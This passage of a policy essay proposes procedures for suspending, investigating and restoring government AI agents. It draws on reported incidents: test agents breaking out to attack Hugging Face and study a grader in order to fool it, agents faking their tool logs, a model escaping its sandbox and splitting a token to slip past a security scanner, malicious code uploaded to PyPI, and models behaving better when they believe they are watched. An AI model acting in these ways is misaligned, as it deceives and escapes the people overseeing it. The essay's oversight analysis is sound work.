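OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in to identify its own agents. On July 17 it had even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Three days later, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so, which is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name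 of an OpenAI server. An agency should ask affected organisations for their records early on, because they may hold evidence it lacks.

Staff blamed the configuration too soon when they made the July 5 repair. They fixed the weaknesses they had found in the server and restarted the tests two days later, but by July 8 agents had reached the internet through another flaw. The people in charge of incident response hadn't understood why the message board mattered.

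The later investigation found that several causes had combined. Software flaws let the agents out, but many also had tasks they couldn't complete. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The instructions didn't justify the attack, because they limited each agent to the specified flaw. OpenAI also reviewed its training records and found that models had earned rewards for getting around limits. In one training run behind the main model, this kind of probing became more common as training went on.

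OpenAI then tested how often a model attacked outside infrastructure when it ran with the software and standard instructions that customers get. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe. It also published only the ratio, without the underlying rates. If the rate had started at 30%, a hundredfold drop would leave 0.3%, or 30 sessions a day at the benefits agency.

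About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI shut down the research model and related models, stopped training them and locked the copies away. It thought it had finished by July 23, but another copy turned up on July 29. OpenAI stopped a risky test of GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the model on sale with its usual safeguards.

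### How the first account changed

OpenAI (2026) first described the incident on July 21, saying the models had broken in to get the solutions to their test. It called the more capable one a pre-release model, then explained a week later that this was a research prototype the company had never meant to release. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, as saying that the intruding agent "wasn't trying to break things".

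METR and Redwood came to a different view of the motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed an automated grader would read their records and reject any answer they had got by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

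OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, August 26, still describes the agents as looking for solutions. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak found evidence of both motives, with 97 wanting information about the grader or access to it and 89 wanting solutions or records of other attempts. METR didn't have time to check the AI's labels closely.

A review panel would need to know whether the agent was motivated more by looking up answers or by fooling its grader. An agency can deal with the first problem by hiding the answers, but an agent that studies how to fool its grader might also falsify the notes that caseworkers and auditors rely on.

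### What access the reviewers had

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. They read records of about 1,300 agent runs, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

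The extra visits improved the findings considerably. At first the reviewers had about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received nearly 1,200 records chosen more broadly, including some they had already seen, and expanded and revised their report. If a developer chooses the sample, reviewers should at least be able to ask for a second one chosen another way.

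OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with the reviewers. The review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. The reviewers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had locked it away even from its own researchers. That was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out replays with the model that had caused most of the damage. An agency's contractual right to continued access should therefore also cover models that the developer has locked away.

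OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published review, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR admits that when it negotiated the wording, it considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. One reader on the forum LessWrong, commenting on a copy of the review titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gets after a plane crash, by law if necessary. METR thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. It got far more data than outsiders normally see, but it depended on OpenAI's goodwill for every visit.

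### A model's reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can read it if the developer has kept it. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' reasoning was often frank. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," which makes it implausible that the limits were unclear to it. OpenAI believes that the software it now uses to monitor such reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

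The agents put a lot of effort into faking records of their actions but little into disguising their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but one explanation it offers is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning, so they may have learned that nobody grades it. If so, a model's reasoning could become less reliable as evidence once its developer starts rewarding reasoning that looks good.

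An agent's written reasoning is better evidence of what information it had than of why it acted. Mythos 5's excuse about simulated targets, for example, didn't hold up. A panel should therefore give weight to written reasoning that acknowledges a limit, and should test any excuse by replay before accepting it. An explanation that investigators request afterwards is even weaker evidence, because the model composes it from the record and may follow hints in the question.

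The record of an agent's actions can also be false. In at least 96 of the runs (about 7%), agents altered what the record showed their tools doing. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but its scan missed some cases the reviewers knew about. This is another reason for the benefits agency to trust the case database and the payment system, which the agent doesn't control, over the agent's own log.

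Reviewers may also need AI to read all the material. METR and Redwood had far too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. Sol made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. A Sol agent reviewing the case suggested that the submission might be less worrying because the other agents had approved. METR couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled it. An agency should use a model from another developer for this work and have people read a random sample of the records in full.

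### The statement of reasons and the replies

A cleared employee gets a statement of reasons before she loses her clearance for good. The agency could write a similar one for its agent and send it to the people responsible for the agent. It should include:

- the model version, and the instructions and permissions at the time
- each act in question, with the database entries that prove it
- the rule or term of the authorization that the act broke
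- the likely cause, and how confident the investigators are
- every test they ran, including those that pointed the other way
- the authority they propose to withdraw
- a description of anything they have held back, and why

The system owner would answer for the instructions and permissions, and the developer for the model. Each will be tempted to blame the other, so each should be able to see and respond to the other's reply. An organisation that represents claimants should also be able to comment, since both the fault and the suspension harm claimants.

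### The panel and the standard of proof

A panel of three would be enough: a senior official from another agency as chair, a technical expert, and someone who knows benefits law and how claims work in practice. The panel should exclude anyone who built or ran the agent, ordered the suspension, or has money in the developer or one of its competitors.

Since only the authorizing official can restore the agent, the panel would make findings and recommend an outcome. The official could be stricter than the panel recommends without further procedure, but would have to give written reasons for being more lenient.

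The panel should decide what happened on the standard of "more likely than not". A different rule should apply to restoring the agent's authority. The people who want it restored should have to show that the risk is acceptable, and any remaining doubt should count against the agent, as it does against a clearance holder. This could keep a useful agent out of service for lack of proof, so the panel should consider each permission separately. It may have serious doubts about letting the agent make payments and none about letting it draft letters.

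A finding that the model itself is at fault could lead many agencies to stop using it, so the panel should make that finding only if a second team has reproduced the fault in at least two different systems.

### Secret evidence, deadlines and appeals

Some evidence will be confidential, including claimants' medical records, the developer's trade secrets and details of unfixed flaws. In a defence agency, some may be classified. The panel should see all of it, so its members may need clearances. The developer and the system owner should get at least a summary detailed enough for them to respond to. A government review should copy METR's practice of stating at the top of the published report whether any undisclosed redaction was important to its conclusions.

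A national security agency may have to revoke an agent's authority based on evidence that it can't even summarise for the developer. In that case, a security-cleared technical expert from outside the agency should challenge the evidence on the developer's behalf. Nobody filled that role for Anthropic when the government ordered it to restrict Fable 5 without giving details.

| Step | Deadline, counted from the suspension |
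|---|---|
| Preliminary report on what the agent did and whom it affected | 10 days |
| Statement of reasons | 30 days |
| Replies from the system owner and the developer | 45 days |
| Hearing | 55 days |
| Panel's findings and the official's decision | 70 days |
| Request for an appeal | 85 days |
| Decision on the appeal | 115 days |

These deadlines are tight but feasible. OpenAI and its reviewers published their reports 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents. A full independent investigation would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies would work (see The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR has acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. The panel should therefore be able to extend the timetable once, by 30 days. The suspension would continue in the meantime, though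 the authorizing official could let the agent do work unrelated to the investigation.

The system owner could appeal against any part of the decision, and the developer could appeal against findings about its model. Three people, two of them from outside the agency, would hear the appeal. None of them would have taken part in the first decision. If they found a serious mistake, they would send the case back to the authorizing official for a new decision.

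### Possible outcomes

The panel could recommend any of the following:

- return of full authority, if the agent did nothing wrong or the agency has fixed a cause outside it
- return in stages, under conditions
- permanent loss of some permissions, such as payments
- revocation of the whole AI system, after which the agency may use the same model elsewhere
- an end to every use of the model in work of that kind at the agency, with a warning to other agencies
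- no finding on the cause, in which case the agent stays off or keeps only the permissions that nobody doubts

The panel may often be unable to establish the cause, because logs are missing, the developer has retired that version of the system, or the fault never appears in a replay. It should then say so plainly and not settle on the most convenient explanation. It can refer a dishonest caseworker for discipline, or an outside attacker to the police, without waiting for the rest of the case.

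### Whether the developer should take part

Without the developer's help, investigators may never find the cause. OpenAI traced its agents' behaviour to rewards in training, using records that nobody outside the company could have searched. A developer may also recognise a fault that another customer has reported, and it can prepare a corrected version during the review.

The developer could lose the contract and perhaps many others, so it has a reason to blame the customer's instructions or an unusual test. OpenAI's technical report calls the break-in an "outlier scenario" and repeatedly mentions the protections in its products. That may be accurate, but a company in OpenAI's position would want to emphasise it either way. OpenAI also asked METR to add a question about whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the behaviour. The question was fair, and the answer was yes, but OpenAI's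 own response to the incident remained out of scope.

The NTSB lets an aircraft manufacturer help establish the facts of a crash but keeps it out of the analysis and the finding on the cause. The same compromise could work for an AI developer. The developer could supply and explain records, help run tests that the panel has chosen, and correct factual errors in the draft through comments that the panel publishes. It shouldn't sit on the panel, set the questions or decide which records the investigators see.

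Some developers may cooperate less with an investigation if they can't control the result. METR had good reason to worry about this, since it had no power to demand anything. An agency can require cooperation in its contract and treat a refusal as a reason to keep the agent suspended. Perez would go further and give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence, which would help most when the developer has no contract with the body its agent harmed.

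### Who in government could do the work

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), studied how quickly the US government could bring in technical experts during a national security crisis involving AI. It found that most of the necessary expertise is outside government. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the national laboratories have some specialists, but their teams are small and overstretched.

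Even the faster ways of hiring routinely take three to six months, so an agency that began recruiting on the day of the suspension might have nobody in place before the 70-day deadline. A Secret clearance usually takes several more months, and the highest clearances can take over a year. Many AI experts in the United States aren't citizens and can't get one. A defence agency can't avoid these clearance problems, but the benefits agency can avoid most of them because its records are private but not classified.

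Each of the existing hiring routes also has a drawback. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow staff and share the cost with their employer, but not if the employer is a for-profit company. It can appoint a company's employee as an expert or consultant, but not to do work that its regular staff already do. Schedule A allows a wider range of work but has no way to share the cost, and federal pay is far below what AI companies offer. Many AI company employees also own shares or options in their employers, so a review panel needs the protection of conflict-of-interest rules, which LawAI treats mainly as an obstacle to quick hiring.

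LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a reserve corps of experts whom the government vets and clears in advance and can call up for short periods. The corps could also review the government's AI agents, which would give its members regular practice between crises. Until it exists, agencies could follow another LawAI suggestion and pay outside specialists a retainer to be available at short notice. Agencies could also share one list of these specialists to avoid competing for the same few people.

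CAISI would be well placed to keep the list. It has voluntary testing agreements with several of the largest developers, so its staff know the models well. But it relies on those developers' cooperation for its other work, so it should provide technical experts and not the chair.

An investigation needn't take many people. The METR and Redwood team spent 18 person-days at OpenAI, although it had narrow questions, a large computing budget and a lot of help from OpenAI's staff. If an agency can't find three qualified people for a few weeks, it probably can't supervise its agent properly.

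### The benefits agent's review

Suppose an analyst finds that the benefits agent has opened 3,000 medical files in two days without needing them, and suspends it. The fault began soon after the developer introduced a new model version. The investigators take 20 of the affected claims and replay each ten times in a closed copy of the system.

| What they change | Replays out of 200 in which the agent tries to open an unneeded medical file |
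|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| They remove the claimants' letters | 58 |
| They block access to medical files | 61, all unsuccessful |
| They delete the instruction to "consult every available record" | 6 |
| They keep the instruction but use the previous model version | 4 |
| They give the instruction to another agency's grants agent, which uses the new version | 52 |

The letters made no real difference, so an outside attack is unlikely. Blocking access prevents the harm but not the attempts. In the statement of reasons, the investigators name both the instruction and the new model version as causes, since neither produces many attempts alone. They also note that they chose claims that had gone wrong, so the figures help to compare causes but don't show how often the agent would misbehave in ordinary work.

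The developer replies that its model followed its instruction, and the system owner replies that the previous version worked under the same instruction for a year without opening any unneeded files. The panel accepts both points and asks which cause the agency can remove most reliably. Rewriting the instruction is easy, but somebody may write a similar one next year. Going back to the previous version would work only until the developer retires it.

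The panel recommends that the agency delete the instruction and permanently remove the agent's access to medical files. It doesn't recommend dropping the model, because the fault is rare without the instruction and blocked attempts don't disclose anything. It sends the results to the agency that runs the grants agent so that its staff can check their own instructions for similar wording. If the grants agent had opened files just as often without the instruction, the panel would have had good evidence of a tendency in the model and would have asked a second team to repeat the tests.

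With the instruction removed, the agent still makes six attempts in 200 trials, and by day 70 the developer still can't explain them. Because of that doubt, the authorizing official decides against the agent and accepts the recommendation. From then on, a caseworker will have to open the file whenever a disability claim depends on a medical record.

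## When authority may be restored and when revocation should be permanent

Even with the bad instruction deleted and the medical files blocked, the official who accepted the panel's recommendation still has to decide how the benefits agent returns to service, including whether it should resume all its other work at once, at 20 write actions a minute. No US rule appears to specify what this decision must contain. NIST asks only that the system owner reduce the deficiencies to an acceptable level, and Perez observes that laws on stopping AI "almost entirely neglect" the kind of staged, conditional return that Fable 5 had.

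### What the official should specify

A restoration order should be specific enough that someone who wasn't at the hearing can tell whether the agent is following it. For the benefits agent, the official might fill it in like this.

| Item | Entry for the benefits agent |
|---|---|
| Cause found | The instruction to "consult every available record", combined with the new model version; a few attempts without the instruction remain unexplained |
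| Repair made | Staff have deleted the instruction, and the database refuses the agent's account any access to medical files |
| Test passed | 30,000 simulated claims, in the same mix as real ones, without a serious breach |
| Authority returned first | Reading claims and drafting decisions, then changing case records, and payments last |
| Monitoring period | At each stage, 30,000 live sessions or one monthly payment cycle, whichever takes longer |
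| Events that would end the return | Medical details in the agent's notes, an unapproved payment, an altered log, or a new model version that nobody has tested |

Payments come last because they are the hardest to undo. The monthly cycle is included because some faults may appear only when the agency runs its end-of-month payments. At full volume, 30,000 sessions would take just three days, so they could miss that run.

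A blocked attempt to open a medical file shouldn't end the agent's return to service, since the investigators expect some attempts. But staff should count them. If there are many more than in the tests, the investigators probably got the cause wrong. If one of the listed events happens, the analyst on duty should be able to suspend the agent again without a new hearing.

### How many clean runs are enough

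Suppose the repaired agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, the agency looks for the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn must be about 3, so

p ≈ 3 / n

The agency needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If it decides beforehand to tolerate one failure, it needs about 47,000 runs.

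A developer can run tests on this scale. OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in one simulation of GPT-6 Astra. If there were no failures and the tasks were fully independent, a test of that size would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 in 18,000.

The calculation is easy to misuse. If the agency replays 300 claims 100 times each, it has 30,000 runs, but if the result depends mostly on the claim, those runs provide little more information than 300 independent trials, and the limit would be about 1%. The agency also has to detect the failures. Reading 30,000 transcripts at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours, so a program will have to check most of them. If the program catches only half the failures, the true limit is twice as high.

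Repeated attempts also make a pass less reliable. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing a 30,000-run test by luck. If the developer tries ten slightly different repairs, each leaving the failure rate unchanged, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The agency should ask to see every attempt and run a fresh test on the version that passed.

The agency also has to set the target failure rate according to the harm a failure would do. At 10,000 sessions a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means about one failure a day. That might be acceptable for a badly worded letter, but not for a medical file sent to a stranger. To show that such a disclosure would happen no more than once a year, the agency would need about 11 million clean runs. It would do better to block the disclosure in the database, as the benefits agency has done, or not return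 the permission.

### Why a test may not predict real use

Even 30,000 clean runs show only how the agent behaves in the test. In real use, claimants upload documents that nobody thought to simulate, and connected systems fail in new ways. Anthropic's models broke into real systems during hacking tests, and its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

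A model may also act differently because it recognises a test. In the worst of those incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic has since simulated that incident, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in the simulation about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating that the setting was simulated.

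The newer models were right that they were in a simulation, so they might behave better when the targets are real. But Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation during the original incident, and it was wrong. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence from that incident one piece at a time, without the rest of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Mythos 5 seems to have favoured the interpretation that let it carry on, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. The 30% should therefore still count against the newer models.

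A model could also pass by behaving better when its inputs suggest it is being watched. AISI raised this possibility about its September test of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic found a related effect in Mythos 5, which, when questioned about its actions, admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Neither case shows how often models in general recognise tests, or how much to discount a typical test score.

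The agency can make it harder for the agent to recognise a test by giving it real claims as they arrive, while caseworkers make the actual decisions. The agent's changes go to a copy of the database, and the agency makes no payments based on them. The agent would see real letters and records, though it might still notice if the copy responded oddly.

Monitoring after the return can catch what the test missed, but some kinds work better than others. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. A monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Similarly, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra has become harder to monitor through its written reasoning, even as its behaviour in OpenAI's tests has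 improved. The benefits agent's monitoring conditions should mainly cover changes in the case database and the payment system.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic resumed their work

In the best-documented cases of restoration, developers had paused their own models, tests or training. The companies, rather than a government, chose the conditions for resuming, judged whether they had met them and decided what to publish.

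OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff told it to post some results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to publish results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published the results on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner blocked a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it needed them.

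OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions and built a monitor that can pause a session. The monitor follows the whole session because each step can look harmless by itself. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

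One of those misses was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on a shared machine. It did no damage only because it timed out, so a benefits agency should probably class it as a serious near miss.

OpenAI found a repair, tested it on real past failures and then restored only limited internal access at first. An agency could copy these steps. In July, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access. But it published no counts, so outsiders can't work out what failure rate the tests rule out. It also didn't specify how long the extra monitoring would last or what would lead to another pause.

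Safeguards on one use of a model may not cover another. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that agents in one of its tests had attacked Hugging Face. Until then, it had focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs. If an agency restores a model for drafting letters under close monitoring, and another office starts using it to write software, the second office needs the same conditions or its own review.

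After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some small experimental runs stayed on hold. Other work could resume only after moving to more secure environments, and safety research moved first.

On September 20, 23 days after that restart, an agent in training that was supposed to be offline exploited a weakness in the internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then again paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. At the benefits agency, a delay like that would allow 3,000 more writes.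 During the monitoring period, an alarm for one of the listed events should suspend the agent automatically.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes resuming tests in stages. After its own incidents and AISI's, the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. Before resuming, it built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check before each test that the environment is sealed and the task is solvable, because agents tend to go outside the scope when they can't finish a task within it.

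Anthropic had also paused its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks. By August 31, most training had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending human review, and others pending an updated classifier. An agency could similarly set a separate condition for restoring each of an agent's suspended tools.

The company had already tried something similar in the spring, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them and required each repaired environment to pass certification again. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Staff who want a useful agent back will also be tempted to dismiss warnings. The agency should require a second person to agree before anyone dismisses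 a warning during the monitoring period.

### A model that failed its test

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of its own test results. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, but only for hacking ability, so those results don't show whether OpenAI has fixed these faults.

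According to Mint, the new model was less likely to slack off on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. An agency could face the same trade-off when repairing an agent. If the benefits agent keeps abandoning complicated claims and the developer trains it to persist, it may start looking for ways around its permissions. The agency should therefore repeat all its earlier tests after a repair, including those for faults the agent never had.

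### How far a revocation should reach

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI will keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. If an agency had barred "GPT-6.1 Astra" by name, it could end up using a later model built on the same base, under a new number, without anyone checking for the old faults.

A revocation at the benefits agency shouldn't automatically end every other agency's use of the model, because much of the fault may lie in the benefits agency's own instructions. But if the panel finds that the model itself tends to behave this way, the other agencies should have to run the test it failed on their own systems within, say, 14 days. Until they have, they should withhold any permission that could allow the same harm.

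Two products can contain the same model and carry very different risks. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with added filters, and Anthropic found that those filters would have blocked all three of the incidents it examined most closely. The automatic checks in products such as Anthropic's coding tool would have blocked two of the three. A finding about a model should apply to every product that contains it, but the developer should be able to get a product exempted by showing that its safeguards prevent the harm.

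**Fine-tuned versions.** Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often on a narrower set of examples. It can add or remove a fault. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and tampered with how its developers scored it, while the same model before that training didn't misbehave to the same degree. In other experiments, extra training on good conduct reduced the biased reasoning seen in Mythos 5. If the benefits agency fine-tunes a model on old claims, any restriction on the original should apply to the new version until it passes the test the original failed. The agency also shouldn't count tests the original passed as passed by the new version.

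**Successors.** Mythos 5.1 behaved much better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation, but GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than the model before it, so a higher version number is not evidence that the developer fixed the problem. A restriction on a model should also apply to its successor until someone has tested that successor. This includes a successor trained from scratch, since it may have learned from much of the same data.

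### When revocation should be permanent

An agency loses little by permanently barring one version of a model, because the developer will probably replace that version soon. It loses much more when the revocation also covers every later version, or a permission that the service needs. In a few situations, the agency should still accept that loss.

The first case for permanent revocation is when the harm is so serious that no feasible test could show that the agent is safe enough, and nobody can block the harm from outside the agent. The benefits agency can keep medical files away from its agent by changing a database setting. But the agency has no such protection if the agent's job is to choose which files to send to outside doctors, so an agent that has sent files to the wrong people should lose that job permanently.

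An agent that interfered with oversight should also stay off if investigators can't find the cause, because 30,000 apparently clean runs are weak evidence of safety if the agent may have altered their records.

The agency should also normally revoke a permission for good if the same serious fault recurs after the permission is restored. A recurrence means that the first investigation was wrong about the cause or the repair, and the fault has now harmed claimants twice. For a mild fault, such as a duplicate letter, the official could reasonably allow another attempt.

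A permanent revocation should cover the version, the set-up and the permission named in the decision. The agency could still consider a substantially different system from the same developer, but as a new application with its own tests.

### A shared register

Another agency can run these checks only if it knows about the revocation. No government appears to keep a shared record of AI systems that its agencies have suspended, restored or barred.

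The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the closest international survey, contains little about restoration. Written by a group from Chinese institutions, it assessed public evidence from 24 countries up to August 31. It included records of "system recovery, reactivation or verification of corrective action" as one of six items under incident response, but published no separate result for them. About 40% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for incident response overall. That figure can't be read as the share that keep such records, because the scoring rules allowed a country to get the top grade with no record of checking a repair or switching a system back on.

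Only six of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for registering AI systems, auditing them and detecting unusual behaviour. In most of the others, a register of revocations would have to start without a reliable list of the systems in use. The study covered only public information, so some governments may have internal records that it missed.

The same survey suggests that countries verifying a developer's safety commitments might record details such as who did the assessment, what they tested, what risks remain and when the next review is due. A government could adapt that list for its own agencies.

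| Entry | How another agency would use it |
|---|---|
| The exact version, every name the developer sells it under and the model it grew out of | To find out whether it uses the same model or a descendant |
| What the system did, and the permissions and instructions it had | To look for the same set-up in its own systems |
| The cause, and how sure the investigators are | To decide whether the fault could affect it |
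| The repair and every test, including failed attempts | To judge the repair and repeat the test |
| The authority returned, the conditions and the next review date | To copy the conditions, or set stricter ones |
| Current status, including "cleared" | To avoid holding a mistaken suspension against the system |

The first entry is there to prevent evasion by renaming. A developer can have a good reason for using two names, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but a new name can also hide an old fault. A hash of the model's file would identify only exact copies, because even a few minutes of extra training would change the hash, and an agency that uses a hosted model can't inspect the file anyway. The contract should therefore require the developer to declare which model a new one was developed from, with a penalty for a false answer.

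If the government responds to renaming by permanently barring every descendant of a disqualified model, it will also bar models that the developer has repaired. Claimants could wait longer for their money, and the developer would have less reason to admit a fault or pay to fix it. Agencies would also have fewer suppliers to choose from. Having few suppliers hurt the Pentagon when it had to replace Claude on its classified systems.

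A compulsory test would deal with both problems better than a permanent ban. If a renamed model still fails once in 1,000 runs, it has virtually no chance of getting through 30,000 runs without a failure, so renaming it wouldn't help the developer. A repaired model could pass and return to service. The test would have to include cases the developer hasn't seen, or the developer could train the model to pass without fixing the fault.

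The test isn't possible if the agency has lost the logs or investigators couldn't reproduce the fault, because nobody then knows what to test a descendant of the model for. In that case, the register should say that the cause is unknown, and agencies should withhold the permission involved from any close relative of the model unless the agencies can block the harm some other way.

Every agency should be able to read the full register, since the next agency to buy the model may have no connection with the first one. The public should get a summary that leaves out flaws the developer hasn't yet fixed and claimants' details. Developers should be able to correct factual errors and add a reply, but only an appeal panel or the agency that made the entry should be able to change the finding.

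## Whether procedures made for people fit AI systems

Most of the steps proposed for the benefits agent come from how governments treat employees with security clearances. Some serve the same purpose for an AI system, while others exist only because the subject is a person.

| Step for a cleared person | Purpose | Counterpart for an AI system | Does the purpose survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting before access | To predict whether someone will misuse access | Tests in a copy of the agency's own service, and checks on the developer | Yes, but almost none of the actual checks transfer |
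| Continuous vetting and reports from colleagues | To notice when someone changes | Live monitoring, and new tests after any change | Yes |
| Suspension | To prevent harm while the facts are unclear | Removing tools, accounts or instances | Yes |
| Investigation | To find out what the person did and why | Logs, database records and replays | Yes, and the evidence can be better |
| Statement of reasons and reply | To catch errors and treat the person fairly | Reasons sent to the system owner and the developer | Partly: someone still has to catch errors |
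| Adjudication | To judge future risk from a whole life | A panel's findings on the cause and the remaining risk | Yes, but there is no life history to weigh |
| Appeal | To correct a mistaken or biased decision | Appeal by the system owner or the developer | Yes |
| Warning | To discourage a repeat | Contract penalties, and discipline for staff | Only for people and companies |
| Shared record of the decision | To stop another agency from granting access unawares | A register of suspended and barred systems | Yes |
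| Reinstatement | To return access when the concern has passed | Return in stages after a repair and a test | Yes, but the passage of time counts for nothing |

### What carries over

Agencies can still suspend a system before judging it and resolve doubt in favour of safety, because a leak is just as hard to undo when an AI system causes it. They should also keep the investigator separate from the decision-maker, since an official can become attached to a theory about software as easily as to one about a colleague. Written reasons let others find mistakes in a decision, and other agencies can act on it if records are shared.

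*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) compares human and AI insiders. Paul Martin used to run the British government's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They suggest that a body such as AISI could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems, much like criminal records.

They found no direct AI equivalent for the usual checks on a job applicant's identity, education, debts and associates, and offered only loose substitutes. A model card, in which a developer summarises a model's purpose and test results, resembles a CV. The place where a company developed the model is a bit like nationality, and the training data is a bit like a person's associates. The benefits agency could learn little from any of these about whether its agent will open medical files.

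Martin and Mercer also warn that many established personnel security practices have little evidence behind them. An agency therefore needs a better reason than tradition to copy one.

### Where people and AI systems differ

**Many instances share one model.** If the benefits agency suspends one of its 40 caseworkers, the other 39 keep working, and her conduct is little evidence of theirs. If the agency suspends its AI agent over a fault in the model, the whole service stops. But a fault in one instance is a good reason to suspect the rest. A suspension order therefore needs to specify whether it covers one instance or all of them.

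An analyst who loses her clearance may lose her profession, so she needs notice, reasons and a chance to reply. An AI system has no career or liberty to protect, so it needs no notice or hearing itself. The same safeguards still protect claimants who depend on the service, an agency that might switch off the wrong thing, and a developer that could lose customers over a mistaken finding. The process can also be more open, because the agency has no analyst's privacy to protect. It could announce the system's suspension the same day, leaving out claimants' details and any flaws that staff haven't fixed.

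**Punishment may not deter an AI system.** The US aviation regulator, the FAA, suspends pilots' certificates for a fixed number of days to discipline them and deter others, or indefinitely to keep them from flying until they show that they meet the standards. Only the indefinite kind makes sense for an AI agent, because an unchanged agent will have the same fault when a fixed suspension ends.

Deterrence can still work on the people involved. The agency can discipline a caseworker who misuses the agent and withhold money from a developer that hides a fault. Martin and Mercer also suggest trying to persuade hostile outsiders that any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider would fail and become public.

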